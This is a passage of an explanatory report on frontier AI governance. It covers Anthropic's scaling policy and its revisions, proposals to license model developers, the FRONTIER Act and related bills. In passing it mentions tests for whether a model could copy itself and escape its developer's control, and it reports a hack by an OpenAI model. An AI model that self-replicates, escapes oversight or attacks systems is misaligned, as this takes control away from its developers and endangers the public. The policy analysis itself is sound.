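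| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to replicate by itself | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat, and states only at significant expense | Red-teaming in which leading experts fail to get seriously dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Left open until Anthropic was about to train an ASL-3 model | Left open | Left open |

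The third column is what made the policy more than a release rule, since weak security alone could oblige Anthropic to stop training.

Anthropic used compute to help schedule its tests. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in methods. Algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute threshold obsolete, but because it raises effective compute, it only brings Anthropic's next test forward.

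Suppose the imaginary company last tested a model that used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and now starts its 100-day run of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. The next test falls due at:

4 × 2.1 × 10^25 = 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about day 82

If better methods have meanwhile doubled the value of each operation, the company reaches the same point on about day 41.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a buffer of six, meaning that a model that just triggered the alarm would need six times as much effective compute to reach the level of real concern. In the worst case, a model passes the warning point just after one test and grows fourfold before the next. That still leaves a margin:

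6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

When an alarm went off, Anthropic could continue training only if the security measures for the next level were already in place. Otherwise it would pause and investigate. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the parameters and executives would consider deleting them.

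The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it would loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

The buffer depended on evaluators being able to predict how abilities grow with compute, and they could not. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one field around the sixfold buffer because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques. Some tests also left out basic methods for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step, and one round of testing was three days late. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

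### A workable pause or a way to keep racing?

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended this approach in October 2023 in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should write that condition into a scaling policy. He also argued that it is easier to get promises about models that do not exist yet, because companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. Once most companies had made such promises, governments could impose them on the rest. He wanted governments to make the policies mandatory, and stricter if possible.

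Some prominent supporters of a conditional pause would have preferred to stop immediately. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, wrote, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." In *We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he put the chance of misaligned AI running the world at between 10% and 90% if companies built advanced AI soon and on their present course. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one that exempted some countries, or that banned large training runs but not better methods. He thought a US law against training runs larger than the current frontier would probably be good, but a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would be bad. A conditional pause could also win over people who thought the danger was remote, since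 development would not have to stop if they were right.

Paul Christiano, who had developed much of the idea, estimated that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. That would reduce a 10% risk to 1%, but he accepted in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction could not fairly be called responsible. One reader called the estimate "wild", arguing that the outcome depends heavily on how hard the technical problem turns out to be.

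Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture saw people like Karnofsky and Christiano as the problem. In their post *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) reported that politicians and investors kept telling them that most safety experts saw an acceptable way to continue, when many of those experts privately thought all progress toward AGI should stop. They argued that endorsing the compromise more loudly than the belief misled the public and made it harder for anyone else to call for a halt. They noted that Amodei had been describing a moratorium as an extreme position. Christiano commented that he had never hidden his views and that he found the post misleading. Another reader compared the compromise's supporters to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 and campaigns for $15, which is honest as long as they admit to wanting $20. Karnofsky admitted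 to wanting more than the compromise three days after Leahy and Alfour demanded such admissions.

Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, objected to the policies themselves. Campos (2023) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that risk management in other industries begins by deciding how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Anthropic gave no such number, so nobody could say whether a model that passed its tests was safe enough. Campos also thought that an exception for emergencies "kills commitments", and wanted companies to call the documents voluntary safety commitments. Campos answered the possible objection that any probability for AI would be a guess by saying that nuclear engineers had begun estimating the chance of meltdowns before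 they had many failures to learn from, and improved with practice.

The two sides also disagreed about how reliable the tests were. Hubinger thought that careful testers who fine-tuned a model could reliably find out what it was able to do, but not yet what it would choose to do. He expected tests of ability to be enough until models became capable of taking over, and wanted policies to state openly that nobody knew how to show that a model was safe beyond that point. A critic replied under Hubinger's post that testers would need methods as good as any that users later invented. The laboratory records from Anthropic's first year support the critic, since the company left out well-known techniques even though it had written its own schedule.

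Neither side thought voluntary promises were enough, but they disagreed about whether the promises would bring regulation closer or make it seem unnecessary. The campaign group Control AI took the second view and lobbied against any endorsement of scaling policies at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, as it recounts in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*.

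### How the promise changed

Hubinger was partly right to predict that other companies would follow. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic (2026). But the promise became weaker with each major revision.

| Date | Main change to Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced the fixed tests and sixfold buffer with a general case that a model is far enough from danger; lengthened the three-month interval to six |
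| March 2025 | Added higher thresholds for weapons and AI research, but dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Gave up the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |

Many of the changes had good technical reasons. In 2023 Anthropic had treated early signs of self-replication as enough to require ASL-3 safeguards, but a year later it decided that models with that level of ability did not need them. It also found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. But the October 2024 version of the policy added a clause allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to. The first policy had excluded other companies' models from the baseline for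 judging risk, to avoid a race to the bottom.

Still, the core promise lasted for a while. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That month the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including programs that scan conversations and block help with weapons. The activation is the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic says that having to meet the standard pushed it to build better defenses, and it did so without stopping development.

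Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic gave three reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost (2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause.

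Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) promises to delay development in only two situations. Both involve a model that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It will also publish regular risk reports. If it goes ahead in a dangerous situation partly because its rivals would anyway, it must explain this and get its board's approval.

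Accounts differ on whether Anthropic ever committed to pausing unilaterally. Karnofsky later said on a podcast that promising to pause whatever others did "was never the intent", a remark that a reader quoted under Hubinger's post. METR's 2023 guidance partly supports him. It allowed a developer to continue if rivals created unacceptable danger and the developer had tried everything else, as long as it admitted that its own work was no longer safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity adds that the company could always revise the policy. But Anthropic's own exception in 2023 was much narrower than METR's, and *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Officials who read that had good reason to think that Anthropic would pause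 even if its rivals did not.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it more honest to drop the promise openly than to break it quietly later. That is fair to Anthropic, but the withdrawal also confirms the critics' main fear. Anthropic withdrew the promise after about two and a half years, before the highest levels came into force, when stopping would have required the greatest sacrifice.

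### The biology thresholds

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one concerns new weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred specialists.

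By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company had supported did not settle the question. Anthropic had applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for other companies and governments to act.

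In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. Its plan at that level is to maintain or improve the safeguards it has had since May 2025, so this did not require a halt. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

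Anthropic had revised the higher threshold in May to more closely match the threat it was worried about. There is no sign that it did so to clear a particular model, but the same company wrote the threshold, revised it and decided whether its own product had crossed it. Even a finding that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold would not have triggered a pause. At the higher level, Anthropic plans to extend the existing safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

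### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's cyber capabilities. This decision is the clearest case of a leading company holding back a finished frontier model because of what it could do.

No threshold in the policy required this. The July version lists thresholds for weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, and the changelog doesn't mention removing one since February. Anthropic relied on its own judgment, and a revision that took effect on 2 April had just made clear that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Under the 2023 policy, cyber abilities could have put a model at ASL-3, and experts would have had to try to misuse the model before release.

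The decision weakens the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure, because Anthropic gave up sales to the general public. It also shows the value of discretion, since a list of triggers can omit the first danger to appear. But the decision applied to release, not training. Mythos already existed, so someone could have stolen it, and Anthropic went on to develop Mythos 5.2. A competitor would also have been free to sell an equally capable model.

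### Could the law do better?

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls company policies a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers mostly borrowed the duty to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They did not set a test score at which training must stop, so no one has yet seen how a legal trigger works in practice.

Anthropic retreated from its promise mainly because competitors had not made a similar one, so its experience is a poor guide to how a law would work. A law would bind every developer in the country, and a company could not amend it by a vote of its own board. It would not bind foreign developers, so the fear of being overtaken would shrink but not disappear. Anthropic now says its recommendations for the industry would work best if outside bodies decided which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether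 they have done so.

The measurement problem would remain, however, and a law is harder to correct than a company's policy. A statute that copied the self-replication threshold of 2023 might have halted models that Anthropic considered harmless a year later. Legislators would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. On Anthropic's account of the biology tests in early 2026, the results would have triggered a rule that required the developer to show that a model lacked dangerous abilities, but not one that required the government to prove the danger.

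## Should developers of powerful models need a license?

A license puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may not proceed until officials are satisfied.

### From application to withdrawal

Anderljung and colleagues point out that a government can license either an entity or an activity. In frontier AI, it could license the company, a single training run, or the release of a finished model.

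| What the government licenses | What the applicant must show | What officials may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Good security, qualified staff and sound procedures | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| The training run | The size of the run, protection against theft, and test results for earlier models | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| The release | Test results and safeguards for the finished model | Theft or harmful internal use before the application |

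No US agency has ever licensed a frontier model, so this procedure combines the 2023 proposals with ordinary American licensing law. Suppose a law requires all three licenses, and the imaginary company wants to start its run of 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. It first applies for a company license, which might cover several models. Officials examine its security, staff and plans for handling accidents. The company then asks permission for the run and explains how large it will be and what the previous model could do. Nobody can test the new model yet, so officials can only judge the company's plan.

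When training ends, the company submits its test results and applies to release the model. The agency can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions, such as keeping the parameters private. A major change after release, for instance connecting the model to laboratory equipment, might require a new application.

If the company breaks the conditions, the agency can withdraw the license. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies work, it must normally first give written notice and time to put things right, unless the violation was deliberate or public safety requires faster action. The company can challenge the withdrawal in court. A company that sells access through its own servers can switch the model off once it loses the license, but if it has published the parameters, other people will still have copies.

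### What the witnesses told the Senate in May 2023

Licensing became a national issue on 16 May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman, IBM's Montgomery and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing the AI industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation (Hendrix, 2023).

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent auditors would check the results.

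Senator Jon Ossoff then asked which models the law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to move up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to write. Pressed for examples, he suggested models that can persuade or manipulate people and models that could help create novel biological agents.

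Altman's two kinds of threshold suit different licenses. Testers can measure a capability only once a model has it, so a capability threshold works for a license to release a model but not for a license to train one. Altman had asked for both licenses in his opening statement. The persuasion example also needs a numerical cutoff, since ordinary advertisements influence what people believe. The biological example is closer to a specific harm, though testers still have trouble measuring that capability.

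Senator Mazie Hirono could not imagine a licensing scheme for a technology with so many uses. Altman told her that he wanted licenses for the much more powerful systems that might come as companies approached AGI. He did not want them for what models could do at the time, so GPT-4 would not have needed one.

Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) before a company offered a model to, say, 100 million people. The developer would have to argue, with evidence, that the model's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would judge this "safety case." An agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a pause, but he told the senators he wanted to hold back mass deployment, not research.

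Montgomery wanted rules on particular uses of AI. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators could act sooner against harms already occurring. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. But she also told Graham that some AI tools might need a license, and later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialized agency.

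Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies, because in his experience industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. The threat of a lawsuit may still make a company careful, as Hawley argued, but it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe whose damage the company could never pay for.

### Three reasons to treat frontier models differently

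Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues gave a fuller argument for special rules. They described three problems that rules on particular uses would not solve:

- **Unexpected capabilities:** A model can acquire a dangerous ability that its developer neither planned nor noticed, sometimes only after release.
- **Deployment safety:** Safeguards such as refusals can fail, and the developer may not even know which abilities they need to cover.
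- **Proliferation:** Using a finished model costs far less than training it, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. They might get it through publication, theft or imitation.

The group compared the dates of several models to see how quickly others could imitate them. Google DeepMind had a language model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Independent researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, although later work found that the method did not match ChatGPT's abilities.

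The group proposed that experts from industry, universities and civil society write safety standards, that companies give regulators more information, and that the government make sure developers follow the standards. To enforce the standards, a regulator could license developers, or it could name companies that broke the rules, fine them, or bar them from the market. Unlike fines, which punish a company after a violation, licensing lets officials prevent one. The group considered licensing justified only for the most dangerous activities and thought it might be excessive for the models then on sale.

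It also required that the government first have better standards and tests, and enough experts to use them. The public may have been less cautious. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported FDA-style approval before the release of certain AI systems, and an April survey in which 70% did. These polls show support for the principle, but not whether people would accept its drawbacks.

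### Microsoft's blueprint and the senators' framework

In *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), a blueprint published nine days after the hearing, Microsoft went further than Anderljung and colleagues. The company, OpenAI's main partner, thought existing laws could deal with most uses of AI but wanted a new agency for powerful general-purpose models. Fortune reported that the company wanted licenses for those models and for the data centers that train and run them (*Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency*, 2023). Microsoft also proposed a "know your customer" rule like the one that requires banks to check who is opening an account.

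Licensing data centers would make the rules easier to enforce, because a data center is harder to hide than a model. It would also suit Microsoft, which already owned many of them. If the law let powerful models run only in licensed data centers, a university that downloaded such a model could not use it on its own machines.

On 8 September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley put licensing first in their legislative framework. They wanted licenses for "sophisticated general-purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, and for models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). The framework therefore covered GPT-4, which Altman had wanted to exempt, as well as systems too small for any compute threshold to cover. An independent oversight body would have the power to audit applicants, according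 to *Oversight of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The framework also included a version of Hawley's own idea, which was to let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), Microsoft endorsed the licensing plan as a sensible balance between protecting the public and encouraging innovation. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that lawmakers would have to define the key elements before anyone could license AI firms. The framework did not specify how capable a model must be to count as sophisticated, or what would make it safe enough to approve. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year, Inside Privacy reported, but he and Hawley did not produce one in 2023.

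### Drugs, reactors and dangerous germs

Supporters of licensing often pointed to industries that already need permission. Drug regulation shows that the government can make a company prove its product is safe before selling it. But a drug company seeks approval to treat a particular condition, so it is clear what a trial should test. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and, unlike a drug, can become more capable after approval. Controlled trials are also slow compared with AI development, as the trial with laboratory novices showed.

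An AI licensing agency could, however, check only whether a model gives substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and leave bad medical advice and biased hiring to other laws. That would make its job more manageable, but it would still need tests that can detect such help.

At the hearing, Graham and Senator Peter Welch preferred to compare AI to nuclear power, since nobody may build a reactor without a license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally issued one permit to build a plant and a separate license to operate it, similar to having separate licenses to train and release a model. But AI has no equivalent to the numerical limit on core damage that Campos cited for reactors. A thief could also copy a model and run it in another country the same day, which isn't possible with a reactor.

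Anderljung and colleagues gave two less famous examples that fit a training license better. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, have their staff vetted and admit inspectors. The inspectors mainly check who can reach the germs and toxins and how well the laboratory protects them, and they don't have to predict everything a germ might do.

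In 2023, an agency could have licensed AI companies by requiring strong protection against theft and a plan for accidents, but it could not have reliably certified that a finished model was harmless. Licensing was therefore easier to justify for companies' security than for the safety of individual models.

### Would licenses protect the biggest companies?

When Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. He worried that regulation might be so burdensome that only the large companies could comply, and still do little for safety.

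A license can favor large companies even if its officials are honest, because much of the cost of applying is fixed. Suppose an application costs $20 million. That adds 2% to the bill of a company spending $1 billion on a model, but 29% to the bill of one spending $70 million, which is Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of renting chips for 10^26 FLOP. Waiting for approval also hurts a start-up more, since it may have no other product to sell while it waits.

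Andrew Ng, who compared models to electric motors in arguing for rules on their uses, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The companies did have an interest in rules that their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. But that did not make them wrong about licensing, and several people with no commercial interest also supported it.

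Altman answered at the hearing that the rules should target OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He said that start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects should not face burdens that only a large company could handle. A high threshold spares these smaller developers at first, but it gives less protection to a challenger that has just reached the frontier, the company most likely to threaten the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply. To keep regulators independent, they proposed rotating officials between jobs and making them wait before working for companies they had regulated.

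Jeremy Howard worried more about political power than about market share. In his essay on the "Age of Dislightenment", he argued that a license would give a few companies full use of the most powerful models and leave everyone else with only what those companies chose to sell. He warned that these companies could then use their advantage against the public, or a government could seize it. Altman thought one benefit of having few leading developers was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. Booker was uneasy about a few companies having so much power.

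The high cost of training already limits the number of frontier developers, and licensing would limit it further. But licensing could also give the public some control over companies that will be powerful anyway. Howard's objection is particularly strong against a license required only for release, because a company that was refused one could still use the model internally while its customers and critics could not.

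### What would happen to open models?

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't carry out many of the usual duties of a license holder, such as monitoring users, blocking dangerous requests or withdrawing the product. A strict agency would probably not let companies publish the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues called open models an important public good because they lower costs and let academics study large systems. But they thought frontier models might need tighter handling until developers could show that sharing them was safe.

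Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the know-how to build powerful models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. They expected a licensing law to restrain companies that obey it but not determined criminals or foreign developers. They also warned that if thousands of products relied on a few licensed models, one flaw could affect all of them at once. They preferred to strengthen defenses where attacks occur, for example in computer security.

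Their point about cost is strong. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance threefold each year, and that chips give 49% more computation per dollar each year. After three years, matching a model whose run cost $70 million would take:

$70 million ÷ 3^3 ÷ 1.49^3 ≈ $0.8 million

At that price, thousands of organizations could build the model without a license, and most would be far below any compute threshold.

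But a delay can be useful. Anderljung and colleagues compared it to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. If a new model can find flaws in software that hospitals use, a year's delay gives the hospitals a chance to fix them first. The delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare, so licensing works best alongside the defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted.

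### Who would judge the applications?

An agency also needs a standard that applicants can pass or fail. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a paper led by Stanford researchers (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2023), argued that policymakers were proposing licensing without settling whether it was technically possible or whether the government had the staff to run it. The paper also warned that measures meant to make AI safer could conflict with other goals, such as competition.

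Without agreed tests, officials might approve whatever a company submitted or refuse for reasons no applicant could foresee, and either would damage trust in the system. Blumenthal told the hearing that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles" around them unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

Altman offered to send the senators names of people who could run the agency. He probably knew many of the best candidates, but his offer shows how easily a regulator could depend on the industry for its experts. The later record of CAISI, with its small budget and unsettled leadership, suggests that Blumenthal was right to worry. Supporters replied that an agency gains skill by doing the work. That is a good reason to start with company registration and security inspections, but a poor reason to give an inexperienced agency an immediate veto over every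 release.

### Altman's second answer

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much following Europe into a heavy-handed system of prior approval would harm the United States in its race with China. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still accepted some regulation, as long as it did not slow the industry down.

The question wrongly implied that European law makes a company obtain a license before releasing a general-purpose model. Altman had already warned in 2023 that regulation might let China move ahead. But that year he had also volunteered the idea of an agency that could refuse permission, and in 2025 he did not defend even a narrow version of it.

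By then, Chinese companies had nearly caught up with the American leaders, the new administration was hostile to AI regulation, and OpenAI had more to lose from delays. His change of position left supporters of licensing without the industry backing that had made the idea seem politically possible. It does not show that he was insincere in 2023, and it is little evidence of whether licensing would work.

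Hawley and Blumenthal continued without him. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A separate bill in the previous Congress would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing.

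### The FRONTIER Act licenses the inspectors

By 2026 the leading proposals in Congress let developers proceed unless someone stopped them. An exception was the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence, which would require federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The most developed of the leading proposals was the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan had circulated in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers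 of advanced AI.

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
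| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), evaluators of the largest developers need a license, but developers do not. To get one, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for its assessments. The Commerce Department can revoke an evaluator's license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had found the problem and recommended a suitable correction. Evaluators therefore have a reason to look hard for problems. They must judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that resembles the safety case Marcus wanted in 2023.

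An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one of several causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. A final order requires a written finding, as does each renewal. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Disobeying costs up to $10 million a day for each violation, or $900 million over the life of one final order.

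Suppose the imaginary company has earned $400 million over three years and spent $3 billion on AI. It counts as a large developer but not a very large one, so it needs a yearly audit but no licensed evaluator. The Secretary could still suspend its model, though probably only after learning of the danger from the company, its auditor or a government test.

The compute threshold has a different weakness. Altman had said such a threshold might need to go up or down. The bill lets officials raise it but not lower it, so they could not adjust it for algorithmic progress. A company that matched today's best models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under the bill.

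An evaluator might also find poor safeguards but no imminent disaster. It could then prescribe corrections, but the Secretary could not use the emergency power. If release required a license, the government could withhold permission in that situation. This is the main power the bill gives up compared with the 2023 proposals.

Another House bill, reported on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026) writes in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill's sponsors were responding to a hack by an OpenAI model. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month, according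 to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*.

### Anthropic's draft would require a court order

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill defines catastrophe by the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act and would also give outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explained.

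| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a court gets involved | After the order, if the company challenges it | Before the order |
| Evaluators | Need a license that the government can revoke | Register with the government and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department writes and updates them | The Commerce Department has no power to write them |
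| State laws | Overrides state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides similar rules, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators without licenses to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also allow developers to pay their evaluators, as long as the payment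 did not depend on the results.

Hashim thought some parts, including those on company security and automated AI research, were better than the FRONTIER Act. There is also a case for going to court first, because a judge is more independent than a Secretary of Commerce and has to hear both sides. The Secretary serves the president, who might use emergency powers to punish a company for political reasons. Hashim himself said that a "capricious" executive branch had targeted Anthropic.

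But judges usually have less technical knowledge than a specialized agency, and a case that depends on disputed test results could take weeks. The FRONTIER Act's short time limits and court review offer some protection against political abuse without making the government wait while a model may be helping someone build a weapon. Its approach is better suited to an emergency, while Anthropic's might suit a slower decision, such as whether to keep a model off the market for years.

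Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had been advocating since June. Within days, after the criticism from safety advocates, its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to revise it. According to Hashim, the head of federal affairs also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

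## What did the 2023 executive order require, and what came of it?

In 2023 the White House acted before Congress did, starting by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to them on 21 July, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

### What the seven companies promised

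The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments. The first was that company staff and outside experts would red-team every major new release. They would test whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or find and exploit software flaws, whether it could control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it was biased. The companies also promised to publish reports on new models, protect unreleased parameters from theft, and help people recognize AI-generated images and sound. Most of them already red-teamed their own models, but they had never jointly promised to let outsiders test models before release, as KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported.

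Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model then released. The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the released models, so the companies did not have to test what they were already selling. It also sets no score that a new model must reach and no penalty for a company that breaks a commitment.

White House officials called the commitments a "bridge to regulation", and the companies meant to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. Tim Fist, in a comment published by the think tank CNAS (2023), thought there should probably be limits on how widely a developer could distribute a model that threatened national security. He also wanted the government to work out how to handle cloud computing, which lets customers train models on rented chips. Executive Order 14110, signed three months later, addressed cloud computing but did not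 restrict distribution.

### A definition based on ability, with thresholds based on compute

The order covers much more than frontier models, including immigration, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The rules for frontier developers are in section 4.2, and they apply to "dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) defines. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), such a model:

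- learns from broad data, generally without people labeling the data first;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is useful in a wide range of contexts;
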